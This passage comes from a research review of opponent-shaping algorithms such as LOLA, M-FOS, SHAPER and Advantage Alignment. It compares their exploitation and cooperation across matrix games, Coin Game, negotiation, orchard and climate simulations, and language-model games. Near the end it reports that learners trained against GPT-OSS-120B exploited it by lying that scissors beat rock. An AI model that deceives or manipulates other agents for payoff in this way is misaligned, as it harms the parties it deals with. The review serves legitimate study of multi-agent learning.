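The labels depend on comparing every result with that of two naive learners, who do very badly in the prisoner's dilemma. Two other baselines are also reasonable: the payoff a player can guarantee itself whatever the other does, and the payoff each player gets if both cooperate, swerve or hunt stag. The table shows the learner's change from all three.

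| Game and shaper | Compared with two naive learners | Compared with the guaranteed payoff | Compared with mutual cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, LOLA | +0.46 | +0.48 | −0.52 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS (PPO) | −0.16 | −0.14 | −1.14 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, ShapeLLM | −0.90 | −0.90 | −2.90 |
| Chicken, M-FOS (PPO) | −1.03 | −0.03 | −1.03 |
| Chicken, ShapeLLM | −0.99 | +0.01 | −0.99 |
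| Stag hunt, ShapeLLM | +2.66 | +2.96 | −0.04 |

Measuring the learner's loss against its guaranteed payoff instead of the naive baseline makes almost no difference in the prisoner's dilemma. In chicken, it removes nearly the whole loss, because a driver who always swerves is guaranteed only the loser's payoff. The shaper takes away the learner's chance of winning but doesn't leave the learner with less than it could have secured alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS and ShapeLLM do push the learner below that level, which makes their exploitation more serious there.

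No learner does better than it would under mutual cooperation, and LOLA falls short of that benchmark by 0.30. LOLA's gain is therefore mutual only in the sense that both players do better than they would have without it. That is the relevant comparison for someone deciding whether to replace a naive learner with LOLA, but it is of little use for judging whether LOLA's play is fair or efficient.

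Some of the changes are too small to classify the gains as mutual or one-sided. Against MeVa, the naive learner scored 0.02 below the −1.98 baseline from Lu and colleagues. Against M-FOS, Cooijmans and colleagues list the naive learner's score as −2.02, compared with −2.14 in the original M-FOS paper and about −2.17 in the reproduction by Lee and colleagues. These scores are 0.04 to 0.19 below the same baseline.

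In chicken, ShapeLLM's baseline averages naive runs that each had a winner and a loser, so the shaper's effect depends on which of the two the learner would have been. This problem doesn't arise with the relabelled opponent, because it beat a naive player in every run. Compared with those runs, the shaper scores 1.99 higher than the naive player did and the opponent scores 1.99 lower, so the gain is clearly one-sided.

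The choice of baseline can determine whether shaping appears to raise or lower the players' total payoff. Garcia Segura and colleagues repeated their prisoner's dilemma with the two actions listed in the opposite order, and the shaper earned 3.99 to the learner's 0.02. With this prompt, the untrained models initially cooperated about 99% of the time, and in some runs they kept doing so until the experimenters added a bonus for exploration. Two naive learners might therefore have kept cooperating for 3 points each. With the shaper, the total was about 4, which is double the 2 points from mutual defection but below the 6 from continued cooperation.

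### Rankings change with the game

Each change from the baseline describes a single pairing, while a tournament combines many pairings. The table gives tournament scores for the entrants that played at least three of the four games, rescaled so that the best entrant in each game gets 1 and the worst gets 0.

| Entrant | Matching pennies | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
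| DUOS | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| LOLA | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| SHAPER | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| M-FOS | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| POLA | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.51 |
| Naive | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| Reciprocator | – | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.00 | – |

A different algorithm came first in each game. SHAPER came first in matching pennies but fifth of seven in chicken, barely ahead of the last two. The ranking in the stag hunt, with M-FOS first and Reciprocator last, is the exact reverse of the ranking in chicken.

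Persistence is a plausible reason. A player who holds out for its preferred outcome draws an undecided partner towards hunting stag, but in chicken it crashes into any other player who holds out. The ranking reverses perfectly partly by luck, since the bottom three in chicken are within about 0.01 points of one another. Without SHAPER, the rank correlation between stag hunt and chicken is about −0.5 instead of −1.

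DUOS has the highest mean, but its lead over SHAPER comes almost entirely from chicken. Averaged over the other three games, DUOS scores 0.86 and SHAPER 0.84. In chicken, DUOS earned only 0.17 points per round more than SHAPER, but rescaling turns that difference into a lead of 0.80.

The rankings also leave out the opponents' rewards. In the prisoner's dilemma, LOLA, SHAPER and M-FOS earned almost the same, at 1.96, 1.94 and 1.91 per round. Their opponents averaged 1.93 against LOLA, 1.61 against SHAPER and 1.35 against M-FOS. An operator who looked only at its own agent's reward would miss this large difference in how the other players fared.

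### Rankings change with who enters

When SHAPER joined the chicken tournament, DUOS fell from first place to third, behind Reciprocator and the naive learner. DUOS had the same results as before against the other five entrants, so the whole drop came from its pairing with SHAPER, in which DUOS earned 0.07.

DUOS would not have kept first place by yielding to SHAPER. If it had yielded as its chicken-trained version did to M-FOS, its average would have risen from 1.52 to about 1.67, but SHAPER's would have risen from 1.35 to about 1.95, putting SHAPER first.

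Rescaled scores can be misleading on their own. When SHAPER entered, the naive learner's actual reward fell, but its rescaled score rose from 0.20 to 0.87 because the others lost more.

The ranking in the chicken tournament also depends on the share of naive learners, who make up one sixth of each shaper's opponents. If they made up more than about two fifths, with the rest divided equally among the other entrants, SHAPER would come first, because it earns nearly 4 from each naive learner.

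Some of the other results depend less on which opponents are included. DUOS would still win the prisoner's dilemma if scores against the naive learner were excluded, averaging 1.93 to LOLA's 1.83. Reciprocator would rise from seventh to about third. M-FOS won the stag hunt both with and without SHAPER. SHAPER's win in matching pennies depends more on its opponents, since almost half of its total gain came from M-FOS. Without M-FOS, SHAPER and DUOS would be nearly tied, at 0.08 and 0.07.

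## From matrix games to grid worlds, negotiation and language models

In a two-action matrix game, a player can defect in one move, and its whole policy may be five numbers that the other player can read. In larger environments, defecting can take several moves, so a learner has to learn to navigate before it can learn whether cooperating increases its reward. Its policy is a network with thousands or billions of weights. Other players see only some of its actions and have to estimate their gradients from samples. Some games also have private information or more than two players.

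Moving to larger games affects some methods more than others. COLA's networks learn from random pairs of policies, which is practical when a policy is a few numbers, and Willi and colleagues tested COLA only in small games. LOLA's estimates of second derivatives become noisier in larger games. Most of the larger tests therefore use M-FOS, SHAPER or Advantage Alignment. These tests can show whether copies of a shaper still cooperate, whether shapers still exploit naive learners, and whether the methods rank in the same order as in matrix games.

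### Coin Game

In Coin Game, a red and a blue player move around a three-by-three grid picking up red and blue coins. A player gets 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's color, the other player loses 2 points. A player who leaves the other's coin alone therefore gives up 1 point and saves the other player 2. Cooperating has the same effect in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs −1, −3, 0 and −2.

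A coin taken by its owner adds 1 to the players' total, and a coin taken by the other player subtracts 1, so if both players grab every coin, their total is about zero. The rules vary slightly between papers. Lee and colleagues keep one coin of each colour on the grid, while Duque and colleagues place one coin at a time. Duque and colleagues also give the penalty as 3, which makes grabbing every coin worse than standing still.

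Lu and colleagues paired M-FOS with a naive learner trained by PPO. M-FOS scored 44.26 and the naive learner −24.62, compared with 4.25 each for two naive learners. Two M-FOS players trained with the self-play curriculum scored 20.56 each. These are totals over 240 rewarded steps, so they can be converted to the per-step scores that Lee and colleagues use:

| Pairing | Shaper | Naive learner | Total |
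|---|---|---|---|
| Two naive learners, original experiment | – | 0.02 each | 0.04 |
| M-FOS, original experiment | 0.18 | −0.10 | 0.08 |
| M-FOS, original code rerun by Lee and colleagues | 0.30 | −0.31 | −0.02 |
| Two naive learners, tournament (estimated) | – | −0.01 each | −0.02 |
| M-FOS, tournament | 0.41 | −0.45 | −0.04 |
| SHAPER, tournament | 0.53 | −0.75 | −0.22 |
| DUOS, tournament | 0.23 | −0.22 | 0.01 |

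(The tournament estimate comes from the published self-play scale.)

Every shaper in the table raised its own reward and lowered the naive learner's. In the original experiment, their combined reward also rose, as it does when a shaper exploits a learner in the prisoner's dilemma. Lu and colleagues found that the naive learner became more likely to take coins of its own colour when it played against M-FOS, which is direct evidence of shaping.

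In the later results, by contrast, M-FOS took much more from the naive learner, but the total payoff did not rise. With SHAPER, the total fell well below the baseline, which means the two players together took 0.22 more coins of the wrong colour than of the right one per step. SHAPER must have taken at least 0.38 coins of the learner's colour per step to push the learner's score down to −0.75. This is exploitation, but without the gain in total payoff that accompanied it in the prisoner's dilemma.

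The DUOS result raises a bigger problem, because DUOS beat the naive learner in Coin Game after training had turned it into an ordinary policy-gradient learner. Lee and colleagues gave DUOS a different kind of rule for this game. After each episode, the rule outputs a number between −1 and 1 for each of nine situations, defined by which coin each player last took. These numbers multiply an ordinary policy-gradient step, so the rule could slow or reverse learning in some situations. After training, all the multipliers were between 0.99 and 1.00, which left the step almost unchanged, and DUOS earned 0.23 to the naive learner's −0.22.

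A player can win easily in Coin Game without shaping anyone, because one that learns to collect coins faster takes more of both colours and lowers its opponent's score. M-FOS and SHAPER have a further advantage because their networks are already trained, while the naive learner starts from scratch. A fixed program that always walks to the nearest coin would be a useful control. Lee and colleagues used one as a training opponent for DUOS but did not enter it in the tournament.

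### Coin Game between shapers

Cooperation between copies carried over to Coin Game, but not reliably. Lee and colleagues reran the M-FOS self-play curriculum with the original code and required at least two of three seeds to score 15.4, three quarters of the published score. The seeds scored 8.74, 14.44 and 22.42, so only one passed, though all three beat the 4.25 that naive pairs had earned. In a slightly different version of the game, two seeds beat the published score, with 29.95 and 25.98, and the third scored −3.48.

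A version of DUOS trained only against itself averaged 0.075 per step, close to the 0.073 of those last three M-FOS runs. It earned almost nothing in the first few episodes and overtook M-FOS after the tenth. The multipliers can therefore support cooperation if both copies are trained on their average payoff, as they were here. Lee and colleagues suspect that the tournament version failed to shape its opponents because its rule can only rescale an ordinary learning step.

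Shapers that had trained only against naive learners did badly against each other, as they had in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken. When M-FOS played SHAPER, M-FOS earned −0.30 and SHAPER earned 0.03. Two copies of SHAPER each lost about 0.2 points per step, judging by the self-play scale.

SHAPER came first with an average of 0.33, followed by M-FOS with 0.19 and DUOS with 0.05. The naive learner averaged −0.29 and Reciprocator −0.56. In the prisoner's dilemma tournament, SHAPER had also finished ahead of M-FOS, but DUOS had won. Reciprocator's last place means little, because its shaping takes about 25 episodes to appear and the tournament lasted 16. Leaving Reciprocator out doesn't change the order of the others.

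LOLA and POLA did not play in this tournament. Lu and colleagues had left LOLA out of their own experiment because earlier work found that its sampled form achieved little even in a simplified, fully cooperative Coin Game. Zhao and colleagues reported that POLA-DiCE pairs took their own coins more often than LOLA-DiCE pairs, which is consistent with POLA's advantage in the prisoner's dilemma when policies are neural networks.

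Duque and colleagues played Advantage Alignment against LOQA, POLA, M-FOS and some fixed strategies. It cooperated with itself and with a player that always cooperates, and a player that always defects could not exploit it. Its scores were similar to LOQA's. All the policies were frozen before these matches, so the experiment tests whether Advantage Alignment learned to reciprocate, not whether it steers an opponent that is still learning.

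*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, which introduced SHAPER, argues that Coin Game is a poor test of interactions that unfold over many steps. It instead uses grid-world versions of the prisoner's dilemma and matching pennies. Players gather tokens that stand for the two actions, and when they meet, the tokens each has collected determine the payoffs. SHAPER also outperformed naive learning in these games. No other work discussed here tests matching pennies in a larger game.

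### Negotiation

In the negotiation game that Duque and colleagues used, two players divide items that they value differently. An item worth 5 to one player is worth 1 to the other. Both know all the values, and they make their proposals at the same time. If the players ask for amounts $p_1$ and $p_2$ of an item worth $v_1$ to player 1, each between 0 and 5, player 1 receives

$$\frac{p_1v_1}{\max(5,\;p_1+p_2)}.$$

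Suppose two players are dividing two items, and each prefers a different one. If both ask for everything, each gets half of both items, worth 3. If each asks only for its preferred item, each gets 5. If one asks for everything and the other asks only for its preferred item, the first gets 5.5 and the second gets 2.5. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 0.5 and raises the other's by 2.5.

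That makes cooperation much cheaper than in the matrix game. If cooperating costs $c$ and gives the other player $b$, a player that responds in the next round can make it worthwhile by cooperating more often after cooperation than after defection. The difference between the two probabilities has to exceed

$$\frac{c}{\gamma b}.$$

If we ignore discounting, this is one half in the prisoner's dilemma and one fifth in the negotiation game. An algorithm that learns only a weak form of reciprocity could therefore succeed in the negotiation game and fail in the prisoner's dilemma.

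PPO learners still asked for as much as possible of every item and did poorly against each other. PPO learners trained to maximise the sum of both players' rewards cooperated, but greedy players exploited them. Advantage Alignment cooperated with itself and was not exploited by a player that always defects. In the published example, its players began greedily and moved towards cooperation over several rounds, whereas tit-for-tat would have cooperated from the start.

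Training was unstable, so Duque and colleagues used the version of each agent that had earned the most during training, not the last one. The results therefore show that the method can find a cooperative policy, but not that it keeps one. The opponents were frozen, as in their Coin Game experiment, so neither experiment tested whether the method exploits naive learners.

### Seven players sharing an orchard

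Commons Harvest has seven players, who see only the area around them and gather apples from six bushes. Apples grow back faster when other apples remain nearby, and a bush that the players strip completely never recovers. Players can also zap one another.

With more than two players, Duque and colleagues replace the other player's advantage in their formula with a sum:

$$A_i^*(t)=A_i(t)+\beta\gamma\,G_i(t)\sum_{j\ne i}A_j(t),$$

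where $G_i(t)$ is again the discounted sum of player $i$'s past advantages. This loses something that tit-for-tat has in a two-player game. If one neighbour strips player $i$'s bush, $G_i$ falls, and the extra term then favours actions that hurt the others as a group. It makes no distinction between the neighbour who took the apples and those who held back.

Duque and colleagues tested five copies of each algorithm alongside two players trained to over-harvest. On a scale where a random player scores 0, Advantage Alignment scored 1.63 and no other method scored above 0.94. However, they trained ten agents and entered the best, as a contest rule allowed, so a typical run may do much worse.

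The players' learned behavior depended on $\beta$, the weight of the extra term. At $\beta=0.5$, players in most runs ate the apples as fast as possible. At $\beta=2$, players in most runs rotated among the bushes and left some apples on each, which gave the group its highest total but let greedy players exploit it. The best scores in the test came from $\beta=1$, where players guarded a bush and zapped anyone who came close. Copies therefore still cooperated in a seven-player game, but through property rights rather than reciprocity. The experiment included no other shaping method, so it doesn't show how this one compares with others.

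### Climate investment

Duque and colleagues later applied Advantage Alignment to InvestESG, a simulation of companies and investors over 100 years of climate risk. Each year, companies decide how much of their capital to spend on reducing climate change, and investors choose which companies to fund. The probability of each type of harmful event in year $t$ is

$$P_t=\frac{\mu t}{1+\lambda U_t}+P_0,$$

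where $U_t$ is what all companies have spent so far, $\mu$ sets how fast the risk grows, and $\lambda$ determines how much the spending helps.

Whether this is a social dilemma depends on $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is very low, spending on mitigation doesn't pay even for the companies as a group. If it is high enough, each company profits from its own spending. Each company prefers to leave the spending to others only when $\lambda$ is between these two ranges. Duque and colleagues prove that this middle range exists in a simplified version of the simulation. They found no sign of a dilemma in the full version with the default settings, since even extreme rewards for green investment hardly changed the outcome, and they had to multiply $\lambda$ by 70 to create one.

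In the adjusted simulation, Advantage Alignment produced more total wealth than PPO and distributed investment more evenly, with the same final climate risk. When the researchers added players, PPO trained on the sum of all rewards found the best outcome with no more than four, while Advantage Alignment still found it with ten.

But Advantage Alignment won by spending less on mitigation than PPO did. Selfish learners in a social dilemma would be expected to spend too little, yet these PPO learners spent too much. Their problem seems to have been poor timing and coordination, which is different from a temptation to defect. The training set-ups also differed. All Advantage Alignment companies shared one network and all its investors shared another, while PPO players had separate networks because sharing made them worse. Every player used the same algorithm, so the experiment again doesn't test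 exploitation of naive learners. The factor of 70 makes it even weaker as evidence about climate policy.

### Agents that adapt within a game

The agents of Weis and colleagues, discussed earlier, play the ordinary prisoner's dilemma but adapt during a game, as language models do. Exploitation and cooperation both still occurred when agents adapted this way, but the two training methods gave noticeably different results.

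One method trains a network to predict what happens next in the game. Before each move, the agent uses the network to simulate 15 rounds for each action and makes the more rewarding action more likely. The network then trains on the resulting games. The other method, A2C, is ordinary reinforcement learning with a policy and a critic.

In this version of the game, mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives each 0. Against a frozen agent that adapts within the game, the A2C learner earned about 1.25 per round, close to the 1.29 (on the same scale) that M-FOS earned against an opponent that always finds its best reply. The predictive learner earned more than its opponent, but its payoff of about 0.9 was less than it would have got from steady mutual cooperation.

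Pairs of A2C extortioners, the stronger kind, were less stable than the predictive pairs. Both kinds of pair moved towards cooperation at first, but some A2C pairs later fell back to mutual defection, depending on the random seed. Both methods reached cooperation when agents also played against random fixed strategies throughout training, so those strategies may be needed to sustain cooperation as well as to start it.

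Weis and colleagues build on an explanation by Meulemans and colleagues, who had also reported cooperation in a simplified version of Cleanup, a game in which players must sometimes stop gathering apples to clean a river the apples depend on. Weis and colleagues tested their own agents only in the prisoner's dilemma. They suggest that large language models could learn to cooperate in the same way, because these models already adapt to context and have trained on varied data.

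### Language models trained with Advantage Alignment

Piche and colleagues had language models play three games. The first is the prisoner's dilemma, with the actions renamed A and B so that the models would not simply recall the game. The second, Split No-Comm, is a text version of the negotiation game. In the third, Trust-and-Split, the players divide ten coins. Each player privately draws rock, paper or scissors, and the coins are worth 10 each to the winner of the draw and 1 each to the loser. Before making their proposals, the players exchange a message in which they can tell the truth about their draws or lie.

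Ordinary reinforcement learning made models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families play greedily in all three games. In Trust-and-Split, the players reported their draws honestly but then asked for all the coins. This parallels the mutual defection that naive learners end in, and it happened even though the models initially had some tendency to cooperate.

Advantage Alignment needs an estimate of how much better each round went than expected. A critic network is hard to train for long conversations, so Piche and colleagues used groups of $K$ games that share the same random draws. In game $k$ of a group, the estimated advantage for player $i$ at time $t$ is

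$$A_i^{(k)}(t)\approx G_i^{(k)}(t)-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{m\neq k}G_i^{(m)}(t).$$

In this formula, $G_i^{(k)}(t)$ is the player's discounted return from time $t$ onward, not the sum of past advantages. Since the draws are the same, differences in return come from what the players said and did. The models also played against earlier versions of themselves.

The results for Qwen 2.5 7B, averaged over eight runs, were:

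| Advantage Alignment paired with | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Itself | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Cooperative players | 134.0, against 102.7 | 44.9, against 37.1 |
| Greedy players | 82.0, against 86.5 | 26.2, against 30.0 |
| For comparison: two greedy players | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |

In the prisoner's dilemma, pairs of language models trained with Advantage Alignment earned 2.96 of a possible 3. Without the Advantage Alignment term, they earned 1.0, the payoff for mutual defection. Language models trained with the term therefore still cooperated in self-play, and they also still retaliated against defectors.

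Two of the eight Advantage Alignment runs ended up greedy, so the averages mix greedy runs with successful ones. If those two earned the greedy payoffs in Trust-and-Split, the other six averaged about 46 when playing copies of themselves, close to the maximum of 50. The same calculation changes how to read the middle row. In Trust-and-Split, a greedy player earns 50.6 against a cooperative one, which earns 17.5. Without two such runs, Advantage Alignment averages about 43 and its partners about 44, so the six successful runs may not have exploited cooperative players at all. In Split No-Comm they probably did, earning about 131 to their partners' 114.

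Trust-and-Split is also an easy dilemma to solve. A player who asks for nothing after losing the draw gives up 2.5 points per round on average and gives the other player 25. By the measure used for the negotiation game, a player's cooperation needs to depend on the other's behaviour by only about one tenth.

Piche and colleagues then froze the trained models and trained ordinary learners against them. The learners ended up cooperating. Other learners, trained against the much larger GPT-OSS-120B, learned to exploit it. Some told it that scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS-120B, running with little reasoning effort, accepted this. The frozen Advantage Alignment players thus raised both their own payoffs and the learner's, as tit-for-tat does in the prisoner's dilemma. ShapeLLM, by contrast, left its opponent in that game with a lower payoff than mutual defection gives. However, Garcia Segura and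 colleagues tested ShapeLLM only in matrix games, and nobody has paired the two methods.

These results partly address the failed reproduction of Advantage Alignment in the prisoner's dilemma, since the method works in that game with a language model and Piche and colleagues have released their code. The results are not independent confirmation, because several members of the team also developed the original algorithm. The method's success may also depend on the model. When the team trained Olmo 3 7B with the settings they had used for Qwen, all three runs broke down and the model's output became malformed.

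The experiments also bear on the suggestion that language models might learn to cooperate without a shaping term. When Piche and colleagues removed the term but kept earlier versions of the model as opponents, the model became greedy in every run. Weis and colleagues had found that their small agents defected when they trained only with other learners. Earlier copies of one model may be too alike for it to learn to adapt to its partner. Training a language model against a wide range of fixed strategies, without a shaping term, would test the idea properly.

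### Games that remain untested at scale

The table sets the larger tests against the findings from the matrix games.

| Test | Closest matrix game | Do copies cooperate? | Do shapers exploit naive learners? | Does the order of methods hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Game | Prisoner's dilemma | In most runs | Yes, but so does an ordinary fast learner | Only in part |
| Negotiation | Prisoner's dilemma | Yes, at the best point in training | Not tested | Not tested |
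| Commons Harvest | Prisoner's dilemma with many players | Yes, in the best of ten runs | Not tested | Not tested |
| InvestESG | Prisoner's dilemma with many players, after adjustment | Yes | Not tested | Not tested |
| Agents that adapt within a game | The prisoner's dilemma itself | Yes, after varied training | Yes, if the opponent is frozen but adaptive | Not tested |
| Language models with Advantage Alignment | Prisoner's dilemma | In six of eight runs | No, the learner ends up cooperating | Not tested |

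Nearly every test in these larger environments is some form of prisoner's dilemma. None of them supports the stag hunt result, where shapers share their gains because exploitation doesn't benefit them, or the chicken result, where shapers beat naive learners but crash into each other. DUOS did transfer to both games, but only from one two-action matrix game to another.

The gap matters most for chicken, because real negotiations can break down. In the original negotiation game, players who failed to agree by the last turn both got nothing, so holding out for a better deal was risky in much the same way as driving straight. Duque and colleagues changed the rules so that every round gives some reward, and Piche and colleagues kept that change. The change gives learners a useful signal in every round, but it removes the outcome that would most harm two shapers that both hold out.
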